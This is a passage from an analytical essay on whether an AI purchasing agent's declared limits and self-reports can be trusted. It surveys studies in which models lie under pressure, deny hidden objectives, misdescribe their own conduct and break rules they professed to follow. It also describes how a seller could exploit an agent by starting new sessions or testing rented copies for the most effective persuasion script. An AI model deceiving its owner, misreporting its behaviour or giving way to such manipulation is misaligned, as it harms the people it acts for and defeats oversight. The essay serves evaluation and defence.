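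Before each task, the model rated statements about a policy. For sycophancy, the policy was either to rely on independent judgement or to defer when uncertain. The researchers also varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, which gave 54 conditions per model. They then checked whether a model followed a policy more closely in the conditions where it had expressed more support for that policy. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent. The table gives the average correlations.

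| Task | Same conversation | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, stated intentions predicted behaviour as well as they do in people while the questionnaire was still in the conversation, but the relationship disappeared in a new session. For honesty, most of the match between stated intentions and behaviour remained in a new session. For risk-taking, the relationship was weak in both settings. The inverse relationship between stated intentions and implicit bias also held in a new session.

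The match could have disappeared because either the models' statements or their behaviour changed in the new session. On sycophancy, their statements stayed fairly similar across the two setups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one setup did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the correlation for behaviour was about −0.9, so removing the questionnaire almost reversed the pattern of deferring. Behaviour on the implicit bias test hardly changed (0.98), and behaviour on honesty was moderately stable (0.45).

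The researchers conclude that statements can match behaviour for two reasons. Training may leave a tendency that shapes both, so the match should survive a new session. If text in the conversation is priming the behaviour instead, the match should disappear when that text is removed, as it did for sycophancy.

This priming may differ from the self-consistency described above. The conversation contained both a description of a policy and the model's ratings of it, and the researchers found that models tended to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. A model may therefore have deferred because it had just read about deferring, not because it had said it would. Testers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the questions in the conversation and replacing the model's answers with opposite ones. The false answers should change the model's behaviour if it follows its own words. If it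 follows the questions instead, a seller could exploit this by asking the agent whether a sensible buyer defers to people who know the market.

When the researchers pooled all four tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive match in new sessions. The correlation for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell slightly, from 0.75 within one conversation to 0.65 in new sessions, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Because Qwen's correlation within one conversation was almost as high as Haiku's, an owner who tested the models only that way would not have been able to predict Qwen's drop.

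These tasks were short and presented only one opposing opinion, whereas a seller might send twenty messages. Several of the models are now old. The size of the effect in a long negotiation is unknown.

### A limit declared to the owner and tested by the seller

The purchasing agent will often deal with its owner and the seller in separate sessions. Suppose the owner asks on Monday whether it would ever pay more than 500 dollars, and the agent says no argument would make it do so. On Tuesday, it starts a new session with the seller and can see its instructions but not Monday's answer. If bargaining resembles the sycophancy task, the owner can infer little from Monday's answer about what the agent will pay on Tuesday, even if the agent would give the seller the same answer.

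A careful owner might test the agent by playing the seller straight after it declares its limit. This would measure *p*₁, the rate of overpayment in the same conversation, but the real seller would meet the agent in a new conversation, where the rate is *p*₀. With the rates supposed earlier, the owner would expect one overpayment in twenty negotiations and get three. The researchers warn that safety audits could underestimate sycophancy in the same way, and recommend testing statements and behaviour in separate sessions.

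If declaring a limit does make an agent firmer within a conversation, a seller has a reason not to ask about the limit. A seller who has already heard it can avoid this effect by starting a new conversation, unless the agent keeps a memory of past ones.

The owner might hope to solve this by giving the agent a more definite character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested this by assigning each model 30 detailed personas. The models' statements became more consistent between sessions in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between statements and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to +0.09 on sycophancy, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.38 on honesty. Nine models had shown no clear match between statements and behaviour in new sessions, and none of them gained one with personas. An agent whose instructions describe it as a hard bargainer may therefore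 declare the same limit to everyone and still pay as much as before.

Another option is to paste the agent's own declaration into the instructions for every new session. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with values. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness against privacy, and used the answers to rank each model's stated preferences. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict, and the researchers used those choices to rank each model's revealed preferences. Finally, they put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again.

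Showing the models their own ranking did not reliably bring their choices closer to it. A few small models improved somewhat, but many did worse, including all the Claude models tested. A price limit may be easier to follow because it is a single number, whereas the ranking had 16 entries. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23 per cent for a set of three values but only about 4 per cent for a set of six.

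### Three models that all professed commitment

A new session may also run on a different model. Companies routinely replace the model behind an agent with a newer or cheaper one and give the new model the old instructions and notes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent follows policy equally well after such a change.

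The researchers gave the same two files to three openly available models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One file described the agent as a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the other held three memories of occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. The researchers ran each model separately and compared the results, without switching models partway through a conversation.

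Each conversation had three turns. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario from one of 12 regulated fields and a list of possible actions, only some of which complied with policy. Some scenarios had no added pressure. In others, the matter was urgent, a manager pressured the agent, or someone argued that the rule didn't really apply. In the last turn, the user always challenged the agent's choice. A separate AI judge rated the agent's opening answer for commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether its choice after the challenge complied with policy.

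Every opening answer scored 4 or 5. The average was between 4.90 and 4.98, so at least nine in ten answers got a 5, which the judge's instructions reserved for treating rules as non-negotiable under any pressure. Yet Gemma broke the policy in 2.9 per cent of its runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 per cent and GLM in 6.2 per cent. These breaches came a turn or two after the models stated their commitment, while that statement was still in the conversation.

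Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their opening question: the scores hardly varied. Every run counted as committed, so the share of runs in which an agent professed commitment and then broke the policy equals the share in which it broke the policy. The study therefore can't show whether agents that profess more commitment behave better. The researchers suggest that a more specific question, such as what the policy requires in the scenario, might have produced more varied answers, but they didn't test this.

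The study also doesn't show whether declaring the commitment helped. Every run began with the declaration, so without it GLM might have broken the policy in 10 per cent of runs, or in 4 per cent. The reported rates cover choices made after the user's challenge and may include agents that had already picked a forbidden option. But even a few failures disprove a claim to follow the rules under any pressure.

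The files raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent, taking it from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. They had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. Gemma's advantage was greatest when someone argued that the rule didn't apply. The researchers think this may be because the memories described similar arguments.

With the files in place, compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek. The second difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek were too close to tell apart. An owner who switched from Gemma to GLM would therefore hear the same promise from an agent that broke the policy about twice as often.

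The researchers also added a note telling the agent that its underlying system had recently changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to its documented principles if it noticed any drift. The note had no clear effect on any of the models.

### Asking for confidence during persuasion

Repeatedly asking an agent how sure it is can also keep its position in view. In people, reflecting on a belief can strengthen resistance to persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether this works for language models. They asked models factual questions, medical questions and questions about hateful language, then argued for the wrong answer over up to four rounds, often with invented evidence. After each round they asked the question again. In one version, the model also had to rate its confidence.

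An earlier version of their paper covered five models and found that asking for confidence made them less resistant in 9 of 15 combinations of model and question set. The latest version, from October 2026, adds a sixth model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and finds this in 12 of 18. The researchers still report that asking for confidence speeds up the loss of the original belief, although resistance increased in some cases for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

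Huang and colleagues now interpret their results more cautiously. In the earlier version of their paper, they called the method "meta-cognition prompting" and took the results to suggest that language models lack the reflective processes that strengthen human beliefs. In the latest version, they call it "verbalized confidence" and offer only possible explanations for the effect.

Their experiment doesn't test whether a model stays consistent with what it has said, because they left its answers out of the conversation history. In the third round, a model could see the persuader's earlier messages but not its own replies or confidence ratings, so seeing its ratings fall can't have led it to give a lower one. Being asked for a rating, or writing one in the current reply, must have weakened the models. If the ratings had stayed visible, a model that began by claiming full confidence might have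 held out longer.

The ratings were still informative. Confidence that began at 4 or 5 out of 5 declined gradually, whereas confidence that began between 1 and 3 often fell almost to zero by the second round. An owner could treat a low initial rating as a warning. He could ask a separate copy of the agent that has the same conversation so far, to avoid affecting the negotiation.

A direct instruction protected the models more than asking about their confidence did. The researchers added a system prompt telling the models to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, and tested it on questions chosen because models had given way on them. GPT-4o-mini's resistance on medical questions rose from 40.4 to 81.6 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 3.7 to 40.7 per cent. The benefit varied a good deal. Llama reached only 11.8 per cent on hateful language, and Lee's instruction not to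 change an answer without a reason had hardly any effect on the small model he tested.

A system prompt also has an advantage over a declaration because the owner can include it in every session. But an instruction to keep correct answers is less useful when an agent can't tell which of its answers are correct. The purchasing agent would have to judge whether the seller's spare drum is a good reason to exceed 500 dollars or only a sales pitch.

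### How the question is put

Whether a model's statements match its choices also depends on which answers testers allow. In most earlier comparisons of stated and revealed preferences, models had to choose one of two options. Mahajan and colleagues also let them answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference". They left these answers out when ranking the values, so each ranking reflected only the comparisons in which the model chose one of the two options.

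When models could give these answers about values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings became much more similar. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced choice makes a weak preference look the same as a strong one, and removing the weak preferences left those that also guided the model's choices in the dilemmas. More capable models tended to show a closer match in this setup (capability and closeness of match had a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but not when they had to choose in both parts.

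When models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many took a side so rarely that they made too few choices for a reliable ranking, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that they acted against their stated values.

If limits work like values in this respect, an owner who insists on a yes or no will get some refusals that sound firm but reflect only a weak limit. He would do better to let the purchasing agent answer "it depends", and to give more weight to a refusal it makes even when it has that option. The agent's conduct can be just as hard to interpret. If it is allowed to refer any offer above 500 dollars to its owner, it can go through a hundred negotiations without its limit being tested.

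Allowing more answers won't remove every mismatch between how models rate themselves and how they act. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, most models acted more impulsively in the impulsiveness scenarios than they had rated themselves on the questionnaire. A difference in topic can't explain this gap, because the scenarios came from the questionnaire's own statements.

### Questionnaires and agents with tools

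Questionnaire answers may also fail to carry over to agents for a more general reason. A model filling in a questionnaire reads a short statement and replies with a number, whereas an agent works from instructions, notes, tool results and messages from other people, and acts over many steps. Psychologists use questionnaires on the assumption that people have lasting dispositions that they carry into other situations. A model's output depends heavily on the text it is given, so there may be no such disposition behind both its rating and its later actions.

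Some evidence supports this. Kang and colleagues cite an analysis of 345,000 agent runs across 80 models, in which the models' descriptions of their own traits were only weakly related to their behaviour. They also cite tests of six frontier models in which safe behaviour in text did not carry over to tool use. *Lumen-bench* found a similar gap within single replies, where models objected to a request but carried it out anyway.

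However, the argument is strongest against general questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also gave the models the Big Five inventory, a standard personality test. Even in the same conversation, the traits that best predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Questions about specific intentions predicted behaviour far better under identical conditions. "I am a tough negotiator" is therefore probably a weaker predictor of behaviour than "I intend to pay this seller no more than 500 dollars for this printer".

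Self-reports can also predict behaviour in a new session, as they did for honesty, where behaviour was fairly stable. The researchers add that differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behaviour, so questionnaires might help an owner choose between models. That works only if the models give different answers, but all three models that Kang and colleagues tested promised to follow the rules.

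None of these results comes from a long negotiation with tools, and the researchers say their findings may not extend to such tasks. The purchasing agent's declared limit is specific, which is in its favour. But how the agent bargains depends on what the seller writes, so bargaining is more like the sycophancy task than the honesty one.

The owner can find out how stable the agent's behaviour is without asking it anything. He could run negotiations with the same fifty sellers twice, in new sessions each time, and see whether the agent gives way to the same ones. A standard result in psychological testing limits how closely any statement could track the outcome:

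*r* ≤ √(*R*ₛ × *R*ᵦ)

Here *r* is the correlation between the agent's statements and its behaviour, *R*ₛ is how well its statements agree from one session to the next, and *R*ᵦ is how well its behaviour agrees from one session to the next. If the agent predicts the same results for each seller every time, *R*ₛ is 1. If the payments in the two rounds correlate at 0.25, *R*ᵦ is 0.25, and the correlation between the agent's predictions and the payments can't exceed 0.5, however well the agent knows itself.

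## Telling an honest mistake from a lie

Suppose the purchasing agent told its owner that it would never overpay, but trials show that it overpays in 15 per cent of negotiations. Its claim could have been an honest mistake or a lie, and the wording would be the same either way.

The owner needs to know whether the agent was mistaken or lying, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. A mistaken agent needs better information, such as a record of its past negotiations. A lying agent already has that information, and would mainly learn from the record which failures its owner has noticed. Pressing for admissions might get a lying agent to tell the truth, but a mistaken agent has nothing to admit and can only guess. When Blandfort and Pawar pushed models to admit more, for example by discouraging answers of zero, the answers became a worse guide to which situations were risky.

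### Comparing a neutral answer with one given under pressure

The best-known test for lying in language models is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the hearer will accept it as true. A mistake is a false belief. Suppose an agent yields to persuasion 15 per cent of the time but says it never yields. It is mistaken if it believes what it says, and lying if it believes the rate is 15 per cent. Trials can measure how often it yields, and its statement can be read directly, so the difficulty is finding out what it believes.

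Ren and colleagues infer a model's belief from the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts two more ask about it indirectly. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contrary statement under pressure counts as a lie. If they conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the statement as a lie. An AI judge extracts the claims from the replies, and its results matched human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

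Ten prominent models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples. Among these models, which are now old, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Teaching an agent how often it yields to persuasion therefore wouldn't guarantee that it reports the rate.

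To apply the method to the printer, the owner could ask the agent in a private session how often it would end up paying more than 500 dollars. If it tells him "three times in twenty" but tells the seller "never", it is bluffing. Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that contain new evidence, because evidence may change what the model believes. A seller's messages contain a lot of new evidence, so the owner should put the neutral question to a copy of the agent that has read the same messages.

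The method is much less useful if the agent says "never" to both of them, because it would then pass as honest and the owner would attribute the error to ignorance. But the supposedly neutral answer may also be a misreport. Unlike a question about a poverty rate, "How often would you be talked into overpaying?" asks about the model's own failings, which already gives it a reason to look good. Blandfort and Pawar point out that an invented account of oneself, a sincere but second-hand one and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript.

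### Deniable answers and incentives

Survey researchers have a method for questions that people won't answer truthfully, and Blandfort and Pawar tried it on models. The respondent sees a list of behaviours and says only how many of them apply, without saying which. Some respondents get a list that includes the embarrassing item and others get the list without it. If the average count is *m*₁ with the item and *m*₀ without it, the estimated rate of the embarrassing behaviour is

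rate = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Suppose the agent reads a list of harmless habits, such as asking for more photographs, and says that 1.9 of them apply on average. Adding "paying more than 500 dollars" to the list raises the average to 2.1. The difference of 0.2 gives an estimate that the added habit applies in 20 per cent of cases, although the agent has never admitted to overpaying.

The researchers ran this on their six smaller models and four of their tests: pushback, picking wrong answers for points, giving in to the airline customer and using a forbidden tool. It took about half of the model calls they used for predictions. The estimated rates showed no correlation with the measured rates (0.00, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to +0.10). If these models had known where they misbehave and kept quiet to avoid being caught, the deniable count should have revealed some of that knowledge.

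This is fairly good evidence against concealment, but it has gaps. The researchers didn't extend the method to frontier models, which might be better at concealment. A correlation also shows only whether the estimates rank situations correctly, not whether models admitted to more misconduct overall. The method assumes that the respondent privately works out a true count. A model that has learned to treat "I would not do that" as the answer will also leave the item out of its count, without trying to hide anything.

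Other ways of making an admission easier worked only for single models. Promises of anonymity did not change the denials. A randomised-response protocol, which gives the respondent a deniable escape answer, recovered a correlation of +0.47 on the pushback test for one model. The signal was how often that model chose the escape answer, and the researchers needed other data to know how to interpret that. Slang, combined with a remark that models do this all the time, also reached +0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on the forbidden-tool test, and the result held up when they repeated it. The other models they tried responded to the same wording with flat denials or noise. At least one model had therefore been withholding useful information, but the researchers found no general method for getting it.

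A more direct test would change what the agent gains from its answer. The owner could tell the agent that he will score its forecast by the squared error, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability of overpaying, *y* is 1 if it overpays and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true rate is 15 per cent, the average score is 0.15 for a forecast of zero and 0.1275 for a forecast of 15 per cent. An agent that knew its rate would therefore have a small reason to state it, which the owner could strengthen by raising the stakes. A mistaken agent would keep saying zero whatever the reward. The test works only if the model responds to stated payoffs, and the most capable models often do, judging by how they responded to bets and penalties in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026).

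Blandfort and Pawar concede that their incentive manipulations "cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting". Overall, they think that models suppress some information, but only locally, and that removing the suppression doesn't produce self-knowledge.

### A habit of favourable self-description

Models answer more informatively when the question isn't about them, which makes it harder to call their false claims about themselves either lies or mistakes. On the forbidden-tool test, their constant denials about themselves did not predict their behaviour, but their answers about AI agents in general had a correlation of +0.26 with it. The models had some relevant information and left it out when asked about "you".

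When Blandfort and Pawar asked the six smaller models about one another by name, each model gave the same denial for every named model. Concealment would be the obvious explanation if each model had made the denial only about itself, but it is hard to see what Llama would gain by lying about Gemini. The denial isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, gave varied answers about the same named models.

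When asked about "you", models tend to state a policy rather than forecast their behaviour, and the two can differ widely. One model answered "I would not" about itself but predicted that a typical assistant would cave every time, reasoning that such an assistant gives a lot of weight to the user's confidence. When the models saw the exact questions, 27 per cent of the paired answers gave zero for "you" and a higher figure for agents in general, while 3 per cent showed the reverse.

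The model seems to have learned to describe itself this way in training, without ever having to compare the description with its conduct. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) suspected a similar effect of training in *Spilling the Beans*. When they interrogated models about misconduct, questions about harm got fewer admissions than questions about hidden objectives, and they thought training on human feedback might have made models more averse to calling themselves "harmful" than "non-compliant". Neither study compared a model before and after such training, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

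This kind of habit is neither a plain lie nor plain ignorance. Nothing shows that the model represents its own rate and states a different one. But if the purchasing agent says that agents like it overpay one time in five and that it never will, it has failed to draw an easy inference. Marušić's smoker also sets the statistics aside, but he at least does so as part of a serious attempt to quit.

### Signals inside the network

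A liar's words and beliefs differ, so another approach is to look for the belief in the network's activations. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that such probes are effective at detecting sabotage and can catch deception that a model never puts into words. The probes are meant to detect what the paper calls a knowing falsehood, which is a reply containing at least one statement *s* for which the model believes not-*s*, given everything earlier in the conversation. The definition deliberately does not require intent to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

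To train or check a probe, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes. In some cases, they can tell from the transcript. If it includes a payment record of 560 dollars and the agent tells its owner "I paid 500", they know the agent had the right figure. In others, they rely on a belief instilled by training. The claim "No argument will move me" fits neither kind, because nothing in the conversation contradicts it and nobody has taught the agent how often it gives in to arguments.

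Testers could create the missing case by training an agent until it reliably describes itself as overpaying in 15 per cent of negotiations, instructing it to deny this to a seller, and checking that the probe responds. They could then run the probe on an ordinary agent as it declares its limit. A response would be evidence of a lie. The lack of a response would be consistent with an honest mistake, but also with the agent having no belief about its limit. It would not make the declared limit any more likely to be true.

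Blandfort and Pawar suggest a different probe, which would try to read a model's measured rates from its activations while it answers a question about them. If the activations contain the rates, the model has information that it doesn't report. If they don't, its denial is probably due to ignorance. Such a probe would need the control that Singh and colleagues used, a classifier that sees only the unprocessed question. Otherwise the probe might succeed just by detecting the question's subject, since models tend to cave on the same subjects.

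Finding the information would still not prove that the agent lied. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief, because a belief is a state that is defective if it isn't true. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about self-knowledge, that one state isn't about another just because the two vary together. An agent's activations might well differ between sellers it resists and sellers it gives in to, even if nothing in the network amounts to the thought "I give in to sellers like this one".

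### Whether a model has a belief to be sincere about

All these tests assume that the model has a belief for its statement to match or contradict. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs could not lie by their definition, but reply that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, and that a model that has learned a fact tends to use it across many different questions. On this view, a model can say something that contradicts its own belief, much as a person can.

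Smolin and Wilder have tested the idea more strictly. They take up the position that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they put 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability and some for a decision, while others stated a threshold, the costs of errors or the odds of a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the rule is

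logit *P*(yes) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The constant *a*ⱼ sets how strong the belief must be before the model says yes, and *b*ⱼ sets how sharply its decisions respond to the belief.

For highly capable models, a value of *z* inferred from some answers predicted the others well, putting cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less coherent. The probabilities that models stated directly also matched the inferred belief fairly well, especially in the stronger models. So there is a reasonable case that a frontier model can hold a belief about a patient's kidneys and be sincere or insincere about it.

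It doesn't follow that the model has a belief about its own yield rate. All three domains concern facts outside the model, and no single run of the network computes how a twenty-message negotiation will usually end. Models gave much the same forecasts when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, so the answer "I would not" is fairly stable. But a belief should also show up in answers to different questions. A model that believed it would never use the forbidden tool would have no basis for saying which of two situations was more likely to lead it to do so. Yet when forced to choose, models picked the riskier situation somewhat better than chance (a correlation of +0.21, against zero for the direct question). The answer "never" therefore left out information the models could use, though that information may have been about AI agents in general.

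Testers could apply Smolin and Wilder's method to this question by asking the purchasing agent for the probability that it will overpay a given seller, whether it would bet against overpaying at ten to one, and whether the owner should pay a small fee for a spending cap. If the agent's answers about each of many sellers were consistent with a single probability, it would have a belief that it could report honestly or dishonestly, and testers could compare that belief with the declared limit. Otherwise, it would make little sense to ask whether the declaration was honest. The agent might also hold the belief only in that conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so an agent could state its expectation accurately to the owner and have a different one by the seller's twentieth message.

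In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who must keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, from the bullshitter, who picks his words for their effect and doesn't care whether they are true. Some of the evidence suggests that models resemble the bullshitter. They admit to less misconduct when a question makes the conduct sound worse, which is a response to how the answer will look. But the resemblance is imperfect, because models' forecasts improve when they see their own record, which a speaker wholly indifferent to the truth would ignore. Frankfurt's bullshitter also wants to make an impression, while a model that repeats a trained phrase may have no such aim.

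It is also unclear whether models treat assertion as something that commits the speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it. The models mostly judged the sentence odd. They accepted it far more often when a fictional speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

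The researchers then asked the models what a speaker could say given her evidence and beliefs, and separately what a listener should infer from her words. As speakers, the models would assert only what the speaker believed, even when her evidence contradicted it. As listeners, they accepted the paradoxical sentence from speakers who, according to the models' earlier answers, would never have said it. Their written reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule, and models in one family, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Similarly, a purchasing agent might know that a promise requires an intention, yet make a promise without checking whether it has that intention. But the experiment was about Robin's beliefs,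 so it is only indirect evidence of what models do before making their own assertions.

If sincerity is only a matter of conduct, an agent can be sincere without having any belief about its yield rate. An owner who establishes that his agent is sincere has then learned that it isn't plotting against him, but nothing about whether 500 dollars is the most it will pay.

### Training a model to own up

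When a model does have the information, training can make it much more willing to share it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right. None involved secrets or misconduct.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task it had to book flights for visitors to a conference while secretly using only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. Afterwards they asked it whether it had been pursuing anything else. They scored the answers with the F1 measure,

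*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of admissions that were true and *R* is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to. The original model denied everything and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Under further questioning it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. It did best when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question and became more open-ended, apparently because it then built on its first admission. A tendency to stay consistent, which can prop up a false declared limit, was helping the truth along.

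The original model's denials are as clear a case of lying as these experiments provide, because the objective was written in its instructions. For the same reason, we can learn little from the result about declared limits. The fine-tuned model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had managed to do it, and it pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before. An agent trained this way might readily confess that it had secretly been told to favour one seller, or that it had just paid 560 dollars, because it can read both facts in its context, which does not include its yield rate.

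The training could still serve as a test. If the purchasing agent changed its answer from "never" to about three in twenty after learning to admit unrelated errors, it had probably been withholding what it knew. If it admitted everything else but still said "never", ignorance would be more likely, though a habit of describing itself favourably might also persist after the training. The owner would have to measure the yield rate again before comparing it with the agent's new answer, because when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to describe themselves, the models' behaviour changed too.

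## What a listener can conclude from a sincere declaration

Suppose the owner is satisfied that his purchasing agent is being honest when it tells him that no argument will make it pay more than 500 dollars. He still has to decide how likely the limit is to hold. That depends on how much more often agents that hold firm make this claim than agents that give way do.

### How far a claim of firmness moves the odds

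Call an agent firm if it keeps to its limit against the sellers it will meet, and yielding if it often doesn't. Let *F* stand for "the agent is firm" and *C* for "the agent claims to be firm". Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is firm once it has made the claim:

*P*(*F* | *C*) = *P*(*C* | *F*)*P*(*F*) / [*P*(*C* | *F*)*P*(*F*) + *P*(*C* | not *F*)*P*(not *F*)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 200 are firm and 800 yield to persuasion. All the firm agents claim to be firm, and so do 784 (98 per cent) of the yielding ones. For an owner who hears the claim, the probability that the agent is firm rises from 20 per cent to about 20.3 per cent (200 out of 984). If only 160 (20 per cent) of the yielding agents made the claim, the probability would rise to about 56 per cent (200 out of 360).

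The likelihood ratio, *P*(*C* | *F*)/*P*(*C* | not *F*), is the number by which a claim multiplies the odds of firmness. It is 1.02 in the first case and 5 in the second. Asking again hardly helps in the first case, where the ratio is so close to 1. Ten claims would raise the probability of firmness to only about 23 per cent even if each were independent evidence, and identical answers from the same model are not independent.

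These shares are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often firm and yielding purchasing agents claim firmness. The closest real figures come from Blandfort and Pawar's forbidden-tool test. Three of its twelve entries never used the tool in the test conditions and nine did, yet nearly every answer denied that the entry would use it. An entry picked at random had a 25 per cent chance of being one of the three, and hearing its denial did not change that chance. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that "I would not" should not count as reassurance. The three models that all professed commitment to workplace rules, and then broke them at different rates, also support this conclusion.

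The owner would learn much more from an admission of yielding than from a claim of firmness. In the first example, any agent that doesn't claim firmness must be a yielding one, but only 16 agents in 1,000 admit it. A claim of firmness can also be usually true yet uninformative. If 95 per cent of agents were firm, an owner who believed every claim would seldom be wrong, but he would have done as well by assuming every agent was firm without asking.

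### What a perfect lie detector would add

Suppose the owner runs the 984 claims through a detector that flags only statements their speakers believe to be false, and he removes the agents it flags. If all 784 false claims are sincere, the detector flags none of them, and the probability that a remaining agent is firm stays at 20.3 per cent. If half are lies, he removes 392 agents and the probability rises to 34 per cent. If all are lies, only the firm agents remain.

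In general, let *π* be the share of agents that are firm, *q* the share of yielding agents that claim firmness, and *λ* the share of those false claims that are lies. When every firm agent makes the claim, the probability of firmness after a clean result is

*π* / [*π* + (1 − *π*)*q*(1 − *λ*)]

The detector's value for this purpose depends on *λ*. If *λ* is zero, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule without a detector.

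Nobody has measured *λ* for declared limits. Blandfort and Pawar's deniable counts showed no sign of concealed knowledge, which suggests that *λ* is low for the smaller models they covered. Frontier models could differ.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that the owner has better evidence than the agent's word, and that it puts the yield rate at 5 per cent per negotiation. A seller who can start a new conversation gets more than one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

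1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5 per cent and *n* at 20, the overall risk is about 64 per cent, the same as for twenty messages in one conversation. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, *p* would have to be about 0.26 per cent, or one in 390 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can lower or raise the risk. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average over printers, because the agent always overpays for one model in twenty and never for the rest. A seller with a single printer then succeeds on the first attempt or never, so nineteen more attempts don't help him. More generally, if all the attempts share a fixed rate that the owner doesn't know, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the risk. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so rates above the average raise the risk by less than rates below it reduce it.

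A seller who learns from his failures has the opposite effect. If his chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, he has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

The seller also chooses what to say. If nine of ten sales scripts each work on the agent 1 per cent of the time and the tenth works 41 per cent of the time, the average success rate is 5 per cent. But a seller who has found the tenth script and uses it in three independent conversations has about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Published rates can hide this kind of variation. In the forbidden-tool test, each rate that Blandfort and Pawar report pools six pressure tactics, so a persuader who used only the most effective one would do at least as well as the published rate, and perhaps much better.

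### A seller who has tested copies

The seller can look for the effective script without contacting the owner's agent. If he knows which model the agent runs on, he can rent the same model, give it the instructions he expects a buyer to use, and try each of the ten scripts twenty times. The strong script will succeed about eight times, while the nine weak ones will rarely succeed more than once each.

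*Game theory*, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, has a model of this situation. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player has an extra option, which is to pay a cost *c*, learn what the other player will do, and then make the best reply. If the other player's choice is *b*, and br(*b*) is the best reply to it, the simulating player receives

*u*₁(br(*b*), *b*) − *c*

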